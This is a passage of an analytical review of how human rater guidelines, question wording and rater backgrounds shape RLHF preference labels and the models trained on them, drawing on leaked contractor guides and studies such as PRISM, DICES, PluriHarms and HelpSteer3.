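*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked instruction guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. Raters summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. An excellent response is helpful, accurate and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters also work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human. These aims can conflict, because rewarding warmth can also make agreement more common, as explained in the previous section. Each rater has to decide how much warmth is appropriate.

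Other leaked guidelines cover what a chatbot may say. Such rules do not help a rater choose between two acceptable responses. Reuters, in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), reported on more than 200 pages of standards for Meta's staff and contractors. These defined acceptable behaviour for chatbots in training and had also allowed false medical information. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude. The magazine Inc. uncovered the guidelines, which Surge last updated in July 2024. They cover medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence.

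The table sets these documents side by side. "Not reported" means that the press accounts discussed here give no rule.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | HelpSteer3 | Model Spec | Leaked guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What ranks first | Helpfulness in training; truth and harmlessness in final evaluation | Separate tasks for helpfulness and harm | Overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity | Fixed rules, then OpenAI, developers, users, and default guidelines | Not reported |
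| Refusals | Not trained; harmful requests allowed | Raters' judgement | Needless refusal is a fault; unsafe prompts skipped | Refuse at fixed limits; otherwise help without lecturing | Surge and Meta set limits by topic |
| Length | Penalise rambling | Raters' judgement | Usually ignore; shorter wins ties | Thorough but efficient | Not reported |
| Political topics | Record opinions; no rule in excerpt | Raters' judgement | No specific rule | Objective by default | xAI: resist "political correctness" |
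| Uncertainty | Reward humility; reject false premises | Reward honesty; little fact-checking | Prefer responses that address it | Express it | xAI: less caution about unproven ideas |
| Left open | Meaning of "much" and "slightly" | Meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" | Meaning of overall helpfulness | Choice between two compliant responses | OpenAI: how much warmth is appropriate |

Long documents also leave room for interpretation. When OpenAI built a model to rank responses against its Model Spec, it warned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that rankings would depend on which model interpreted it.

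### The reasons raters gave

Written justifications show some of what raters had in mind, but guidelines shape those too. HelpSteer3 limited raters to one or two sentences when explaining a preference, which its predecessor, HelpSteer2, had not done. The average justification fell from 483 characters to 215. Wang and colleagues counted how many justifications contained words associated with each quality.

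| Quality mentioned | HelpSteer2, no such limit | HelpSteer3, one or two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Clarity and coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 9.2% |

Every figure fell, with mentions of correctness down by about a quarter and mentions of helpfulness by more than half. Raters may have cared just as much about helpfulness but, with less space, left out the general verdict and kept the specific reason for it. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, which may explain some of the change. An auditor who used such justifications to infer raters' values could mistake the effect of a word limit for a change in values.

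Raters of code received extra instructions on code comments and style. Their justifications mentioned length 38.0% of the time, compared with 31.3% for general prompts, and complexity 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute both differences to the extra instructions, though code may prompt such remarks anyway.

### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and researchers compared the results with their own. The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging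 and on ranking, and six out of seven for the written answers, but made the final selection subjectively.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% (about four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for 5% each. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. All 19 said the instructions were clear, although InstructGPT's raters disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. Most comparisons in the training data came from a single rater, so the dataset records little of this disagreement.

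Anthropic recruited mainly US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues assessed these workers by how sophisticated and varied their messages were, not by their labels. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting discussions would also be better judges of responses.

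HelpSteer3 required raters of science prompts to have a relevant degree, raters of code to have experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters to be fluent in the relevant language. Of the raters who judged general prompts, 85% came from the United States, Britain and Canada. Those who judged code were more geographically mixed, with 25% from the United States, 20% from India and 15% from Egypt.

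### Why agreement can rise without better labels

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two standard ways to screen raters: by their agreement with one another and with experts. Both can remove careless raters, and on factual questions the experts may be right. On matters of taste or values, however, screening can replace a range of opinions with the researchers' own.

Suppose that raters must choose between thorough and concise answers that are equally correct. Of the candidates, 60% always choose the thorough answer and 40% always choose the concise one, so two random candidates agree 52% of the time. The researchers prefer thorough answers, and their screening test removes three-quarters of the candidates who don't. Agreement then rises to about 76%, although no rater has become a better judge. The share of labels favouring thorough answers rises from 60% to 86%, and under the Bradley-Terry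 model, the score difference between thorough and concise answers grows from 0.41 to 1.79. If users are as divided as the original candidates were, the screened labels represent them less well.

OpenAI's screened raters, who produced the training data, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same vendors, which took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed more often, at 77.3%. Both figures have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The screened raters may have noticed subtler problems, or the two groups may have judged responses that differed in difficulty. Either way, agreement alone is a poor measure of quality.

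Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of their training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the models learned preferences common to the whole pool. It doesn't show that people outside the pool share those preferences, because a bias common to all five groups could also produce a small drop.

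Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, in a sample of about 320 comparisons. The largest reward model trained on the raters' labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. One likely explanation is that training on many labels averaged out some of the raters' random errors. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 can't be compared with these percentages because it is a different measure and describes filtered data.

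### From guidelines to labels

Guidelines are evidence of what a developer intended, but raters may not follow them. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to contractors on several OpenAI projects who had been told not to use AI in their work. Two of them said people had been fired for doing so. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst.

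These accounts don't show how common such behaviour is. Sabotage by a few people would have a limited effect. If one rater in 20 always chose the response they thought was worse, a 60% preference would fall to about 59%. Hidden use of AI could matter more, because a developer who believed the labels were human would have no reason to check them for a chatbot's biases.

Working conditions can also make rating harder. *The Guardian* interviewed people who rate answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. According to an extract in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one worker's job was to choose whichever of two responses better fitted the guidelines and rate it on any violations. Another said tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications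 Workers of America, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the workers' problems.

Even if raters follow the guidelines, the model may not learn them. According to OpenAI's 2026 article, its models fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, miss unusual situations, or generalise in unintended ways. Outsiders can test a model against published rules, as *SpecEval* (2025) does by having one model write prompts for each rule and another judge the answers. Such a test doesn't show whether a failure comes from the guidelines, the raters or the training.

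Researchers would need the rater guides and the labels to trace the cause, but companies rarely release either. Interconnects' newsletter article *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* says one reason is that preference data often fall under complex contracts with the companies that supply them. OpenAI notes that the Spec does not fully describe its training or all its internal policies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the number of raters, their nationalities, the screening cutoffs and the agreement rates. For its current projects, even the figure of more than 10,000 contractors comes from an internal document that Cox obtained.

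## Experiments that change the wording of the question

OpenAI suspected that telling raters to reward humility had made InstructGPT hedge too much, but did not repeat the labelling without that instruction. A proper test would randomly assign raters to different wordings, have them all judge the same pairs of responses, and train a model on each set of labels. Researchers have run parts of this test, but in the experiment that changed only the question, people judged the routes of a delivery van in a simple computer game rather than responses from a language model.

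### A delivery van and three questions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a van moves around a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Raters learned the rules by driving the van, then compared pairs of short routes that started in the same place.

The researchers tested whether the question's wording could move raters towards a particular standard of judgement. One standard, partial return, counts only the points the van collects on the route shown. Another, regret, measures how far the van's moves fall short of the best available. A van that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination does better by partial return than one that heads straight there, but worse by regret.

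Nine raters saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Nine others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which pointed them towards partial return. The last nine saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which pointed them towards regret. Each group gave about 440 usable labels.

The question about immediate outcomes raised the share of labels that matched partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%. The question about decision-making had no clear effect: 68.7% of labels matched regret, compared with 69.9% under the neutral question. Most labels already matched regret under the neutral question, which left less room for an increase.

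The first result is statistically significant in the paper's tests, but those tests treat every label as independent, even though each group's labels came from only nine people. If labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, 434 labels would carry about as much information as 76 independent ones, and a ten-point gap could plausibly be due to chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried stronger interventions. The table gives the share of labels that matched each standard, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers steered towards that standard.

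| Intervention | Raters per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Lesson with practice and feedback | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Same lesson, then labelling in a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Relevant numbers shown on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Teaching raters a standard worked better than hinting at it in the question, but only the simpler standard, partial return, carried over to the different game. Raters who had learned to calculate regret agreed with it more than the other group agreed with partial return, but they found it harder to focus and rated themselves as worse at applying it. Commercial rater guidelines are often complicated, so raters may accept a rule and still fail to follow it.

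Wording can also have unintended effects. In a follow-up with ten raters per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random location. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that raters would reward good outcomes, including lucky ones. Instead, the labels moved significantly towards regret, a standard that ignores luck. Their movement towards the intended standard was not significant.

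The sizes of these effects don't show what would happen with text. Partial return and regret differ when a rater judges a sequence of moves, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference largely disappears when a rater judges a single response from a language model. But they also cite other experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement. If raters do the same, even a sentence telling them what their labels are for could change the data.

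### Whether raters have a preference at all

Rewording a question can redirect a rater's preference only if the rater already has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no preference. They draw on survey research that began with a 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random.

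Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories. They applied these categories to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and found 44 cases where a rater's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | One rater's scores for the same response | Share of the 44 cases | Proposed treatment |
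|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen raters |
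| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be forming | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% | Use for training |

The team looked only at inconsistent labels, so the 2% does not estimate how many labels in PRISM are genuine. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they classed an answer as a non-attitude largely when they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another. Unsurprisingly, all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category. The team matched only the prompt, the response and the model, so the conversation before the response could have differed between the two ratings.

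Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to identify unstable answers with less reliance on interpretation. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two responses, or check whether the rater takes a consistent position across items that involve the same value. Different answers over time suggest a non-attitude, and different answers to equivalent wordings suggest a constructed preference. A choice that changes with the order of the responses suggests the rater is taking shortcuts. On a 100-point scale, the team treats scores within 15 points of each other as consistent.

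### The same request in different words

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. They identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. This comparison varies the request that raters judge and keeps the instructions the same.

In one pair, the first request was for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The second was for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first request 100 and the second 0. Across all three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons.

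Rewording a question can change individual raters' scores with or without shifting the average. For a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average barely moved, from 48.2 to 49.3, because increases and decreases cancelled out, much like random error. For the reactor pair, 24.2% of raters changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Collecting more scores for either wording would not remove this shift in the average.

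Raters may have had a reason to treat the reactor requests differently, since "maximise power output" could sound like an engineering goal while "ignoring alarms" suggests recklessness. The finding is also based on only three pairs, which one researcher judged to be equivalent. The third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, produced large changes in just 5% of raters, perhaps because almost everyone saw both questions as harmless.

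Four other pairs differed in substance, so one request should have scored as more harmful. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the rater scored the milder request more than 15 points higher. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. A subtle difference in wording cannot easily explain those scores, but the rater could have misread the scale.

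### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 separating harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

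The measure of inconsistency also differs from the repeated-item test. The researchers grouped requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of a rater's scores within each theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A high ratio means that the rater's scores varied a lot within a theme.

This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from a safety question to a demand for instructions. A rater who scores all five at 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to their danger looks much less so. The finding that consistent raters are stricter may therefore partly reflect how finely raters distinguish between requests. Removing the less consistent half of raters could make a model more cautious without making its training data more accurate.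 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Unstable choices as weak preferences

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that an unstable choice can still carry information. If a rater picks response A over response B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a preference can be reasonable, except when the choice reflects a non-attitude or depends on irrelevant features such as wording.

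Non-attitudes, or answers from raters who have no real opinion, matter less if those raters choose at random, because random error favours neither response. They are a bigger problem if the raters share a habit, such as picking the first or longer response.

Dependence on wording is more serious because most projects use only one set of guidelines. Suppose raters would pick response A over response B 80% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. A model trained on labels from the first wording would learn to score A 1.39 higher than B, while one trained on labels from the second would learn to score B 0.41 higher than A. In an even mix of the two sets of labels, A would win 60% of the time, a weak preference that a developer could reasonably use if both wordings were equally valid. But a developer who used only one wording could not tell from the data that the other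 gave a different result.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Guidelines can also make raters disagree even when each has a stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If a user is nervous about a job interview, the first rater would pick a response that lists common interview questions, and the second would pick one that offers reassurance.

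Two raters who interpret a word differently could both pass every consistency test, because each would make the same choice on another day, under an equivalent wording, or with the responses in the opposite order. If 60% of raters read the word one way and 40% the other, the labels would show the same 60:40 split as they would if all the raters agreed on the meaning but disagreed about which response was better.

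If raters disagree because they hold different values, a developer might train a model that adapts to different users, but if they are answering different questions, the developer should first clarify the guidelines. The labels in HelpSteer3-Preference, whose first criterion was overall helpfulness, could contain both kinds of disagreement.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria. They also suggest differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that finds items on which otherwise comparable members of different groups respond differently. For example, a developer could check whether two groups that agree on factual questions disagree whenever a user is upset.

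### Examples that raters copy

Guidelines usually contain examples as well as definitions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the influence of such examples in 14 language-understanding benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written test questions. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one phrase pattern, and about 61% of the questions crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example in the instructions began with some version of "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the finished test set.

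To check whether the examples caused this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without examples. The "how long" pattern appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, the phrase "what is the name" and its variants appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without.

The pattern affected models too. Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On questions without the pattern, smaller models scored 24.5% lower on average across seven benchmarks, and larger models scored 8.3% lower across six. This comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because questions without the pattern may also have been harder.

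People have more opportunity to copy when they write a question than when they choose between two finished responses. Still, an example in rater guidelines could have a similar influence. If every model answer in the guidelines had bullet points, raters might come to treat them as a sign of quality, even if no rule mentioned them. Parmar and colleagues did not collect preference labels, so their results make this plausible but do not show that it happens.

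### From instructions to a trained model

The most complete test of different rating instructions used a model as the rater. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9 under six rating prompts. They turned each set of scores into preference pairs and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. The prompts being answered and the number of training pairs stayed the same. The table gives the average result on five benchmarks of conversation, reasoning, coding and other skills.

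| How the rating model scored responses | Average after training |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| One at a time, with no guidelines | 43.45 |
| In pairs, with no guidelines | 41.47 |
| In pairs, with an explanation first | 41.75 |
| In pairs, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| In pairs, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| In pairs, with a detailed checklist and an explanation | 40.33 |

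The simplest method beat the most complex by 3.1 points, but guidelines account for only part of the gap. Scoring responses one at a time instead of in pairs lowered the average by about two points, and replacing the general guidelines with a detailed checklist lowered it by another 0.9. Adding general guidelines, an explanation or both to plain pairwise scoring changed the average by less than 0.3 points, which is too little to draw a conclusion from single averages.

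He and colleagues conclude that complex instructions can interfere with a capable model's own judgement, but their guidelines were a weak test of this. The general guidelines only described the scale, for example by defining 8 or 9 as "exceptional". For the checklists, a much smaller model wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions per prompt, and the rating model had to base its score on the number of "yes" answers. A bad checklist could lower label quality even if a good one would raise it.

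Benchmark scores also don't fully measure whether guidelines work. A developer might write a rule to make answers shorter, more cautious or more politically neutral, and accept a slightly lower score in return. Such a rule works if the tuned model changes in the way the developer intended, which He and colleagues did not test.

Other experiments trained models on labels from people but varied something other than the guidelines. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five designs of a task in which they flagged hate speech and offensive language. The share of text that people flagged varied considerably between designs, as did the predictions of models trained on the labels from each. The models were versions of BERT, an early language model, used as classifiers, and the labels did not compare chatbot responses.

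*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) comes closer to modern preference data. It compares two formats on the same prompts and responses, one in which raters score each response separately and one in which they compare two. In early experiments, separate scores converted into preferences worked less well for training Bradley-Terry reward models. The researchers suspect that scoring responses one by one gives raters different expectations from comparing them directly.

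A brief search of arXiv, a public repository of research papers, found no study that gave raters different versions of real guidelines, collected their labels on model responses, and trained a model on the labels from each version. Companies may have run such tests privately. In their survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues wrote two questions about the same chatbot response, one about how much people "like" it and one about how much they "prefer" it. They report results only for reworded requests, and they did not train a model on the answers.

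The missing test could start with OpenAI's two orders of priority from 2022. One group of raters would put helpfulness first, another would put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and both would judge the same responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often raters pick a certain kind of response, researchers would need about 1,600 independent labels per version. If each rater supplied 50 labels and those labels had a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need about 9,200 labels per version, from about 185 raters. HelpSteer3-Preference involved more than 6,400 people, so a large developer could easily run a test of this size.

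## Differences between groups of raters and the models trained on their labels

Researchers can study how raters' backgrounds affect their labels by giving a varied group the same guidelines, recording details such as age, gender, nationality or politics, and comparing the labels. These studies have found clear differences on some topics and almost none on others. In one project, researchers also trained models on each group's labels, and the models behaved slightly differently.

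### Three surveys of raters

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, covers the most countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening prompt in 50 words or fewer, and the rater scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Raters had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the 68,371 scores reflect their own standards.

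The raters' backgrounds affected the prompts as well as the scores. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Kirk and colleagues estimated how strongly each identity was linked to each of 22 topics, and 11% of the links were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone.

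The groups also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US raters, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. Some may come from what people asked about, since certain models did well on controversial questions and poorly in ordinary conversation. But preferences also differed among people who asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists.

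Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the result tended to be worse for the US sample as a whole than when a representative group of 100 people chose. When 100 White Americans chose, the average rating across the whole sample tended to rise, but non-White people were worse off. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of coming first against the other models in a conversation.

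Because PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, few of them scored the same response. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead collected many ratings of each conversation. In one part, 123 US raters judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation instead of the usual three to five. In the other part, 173 raters in the United States and India supplied 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations.

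The raters were more lenient than the safety experts. An expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of all the conversations, the expert saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4% the majority saw a problem and the expert did not. A model trained on the experts' labels would probably be more cautious than one trained on the majority's.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together. In one of their examples, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because the groups are small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration.

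Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found that race alone made no clear difference to safety ratings, but some combinations of race and gender did. The estimated odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were less than half those for a White man, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe. Many analyses would miss such combined effects. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), for instance, treats a preference as a baseline plus separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, although their text and a figure caption disagree about its direction.

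*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences. Its 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, judged 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters per dilemma. They chose between an action that expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and one that went against it. In one dilemma, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team must decide whether to admit it.

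Men chose the empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. Both groups chose the impulsive action 42% of the time. American and English raters each chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Among groups with more than 100 ratings, the largest gap on any trait was six points: raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

### Why the surveys reached different results

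Topic is one likely reason. Kirk and colleagues asked for controversial conversations, and about 22% of the 350 DICES conversations concerned race and 14% politics. The dilemmas, by contrast, concerned questions such as whether to book a cheap holiday before checking one's savings. PRISM's survey also suggests that people differ more on values than on competence. Raters scored the importance of a model being factual, fluent or helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. The average for reflecting their values was 54, with answers across the whole scale.

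The form of the question can also magnify small differences in strictness between groups. DICES raters answered 16 or 24 separate safety questions, and one "yes" was enough to mark a conversation as unsafe. If one group said "yes" to each question 2% of the time and another 3% of the time, and the answers were independent, then with 16 questions the first group would mark 28% of conversations as unsafe and the second 39%.

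The figures from Taubenfeld and colleagues are averages over many dilemmas, which can hide differences between groups. If men favoured the empathetic action in 60% of choices about work and 40% of choices about family, and women did the reverse, both would average 50%. The researchers also wrote the dilemmas so that the better choice sometimes expressed the trait and sometimes went against it, so any group that responded sensibly to the details would average near the middle.

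The surveys also differ in statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The study of dilemmas had ten raters per dilemma, far too few to compare groups on a single one. It is good evidence that men and women, or Americans and English people, value empathy about equally overall, but it can't show whether they disagree about particular cases, and it gives no breakdown by race or politics. Even in DICES, with about 25 people in each of the larger racial groups, researchers could reliably detect only gaps of around 40 points or more on a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that letting people choose their own topics limited their statistical power.

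### Training models on each group's labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ratings they collected. They took gender-related prompts from public test sets, including a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters wrote the responses, sometimes when instructed to answer as a believer in patriarchy, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. The team selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs and had them translated into German.

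The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each judged five pairs, and each pair had about three raters on average. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that a response was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

The next table gives every statistically significant difference between groups, after adjustment for the other characteristics.

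| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 18% lower |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 58% higher |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher |
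| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower |

The percentages Ali and colleagues report are differences in odds, so they sound larger than the differences in how many raters agreed. Their summary of the first row is that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men agreed. The 44% difference between Black and White raters corresponds to a rise from 50% to 59% agreement.

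The abstract also mistakenly gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness. In the regression tables, 27.9% is the difference on sensitivity, and the difference on emotional awareness is 27.1%. The error remains in the abstract of the version that Ali and colleagues published in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it does not affect the argument.

The researchers tested 14 rater characteristics against ratings of five qualities, making 70 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results, and they found seven. At least three would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests: men's lower ratings for bias, Black raters' higher ratings for sensitivity, and the age difference on helpfulness. The gender difference on toxicity and both political differences would not. Living in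 Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to ratings of any quality.

Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. It was 0.38 for both men and women.

In their first training experiment, Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on labels from one group at a time. They were "uncensored" versions, without the usual safety training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the toxicity of their answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

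On average across the seven, models trained on women's labels scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's labels. Models trained on liberal raters' labels scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative raters' labels, and models trained on White raters' labels scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' labels. A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini judged about five more responses in every hundred emotionally aware. In each comparison, the choice of group made no significant difference to the quality that the labels did not cover.

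### Do the trained models reflect the groups' values?

Conservative and Black raters gave responses higher scores for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their labels scored lower on it. A partial explanation is that DPO learns only which of two responses scored higher, so a group's general leniency has no effect. For example, a strict rater who gives two responses 4 and 2 produces the same preference label as a generous rater who gives them 5 and 3.

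Leniency can still reduce the number of usable preference pairs. If the strict rater scores two good responses 5 and 4, and the generous rater gives both a 5, only the strict rater's scores produce a pair. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings from each group, which does not guarantee an equal number of pairs. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's labels scored better, which fits this explanation. The differences between models might then come more from how finely each group used the scale than from what each group valued.

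GPT-4o-mini's scoring could also be responsible, because its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal or White raters. A model could then suit Black raters better and still get a lower score. Testing this would require ratings of both models' answers by people from both groups, which Ali and colleagues did not collect.

They checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. With so few responses, that figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A consistent bias in its scores toward one style of empathy is a bigger concern than random errors, because it could account for differences as small as those between the trained models.

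The groups also did not rate the same pairs. The survey had 138 Black raters, who supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality. If the researchers matched these with 690 ratings from White raters, and everyone saw a random selection, each dataset would cover about 570 of the 1,761 pairs, and only about 185 pairs would appear in both. Two random groups of White raters would also produce somewhat different models under these conditions. Without measuring how different those models would be, it is hard to know how much of the 0.046 difference is related to race.

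Testing seven models does not solve this, because all seven learned from the same two sets of labels. The reported p-values, between 0.001 and 0.010, account for variation between models and their answers but not for chance in which people rated which pairs. The experiment shows that labels from different groups can produce measurably different models, but it is weaker evidence that the models took on those groups' values.

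### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

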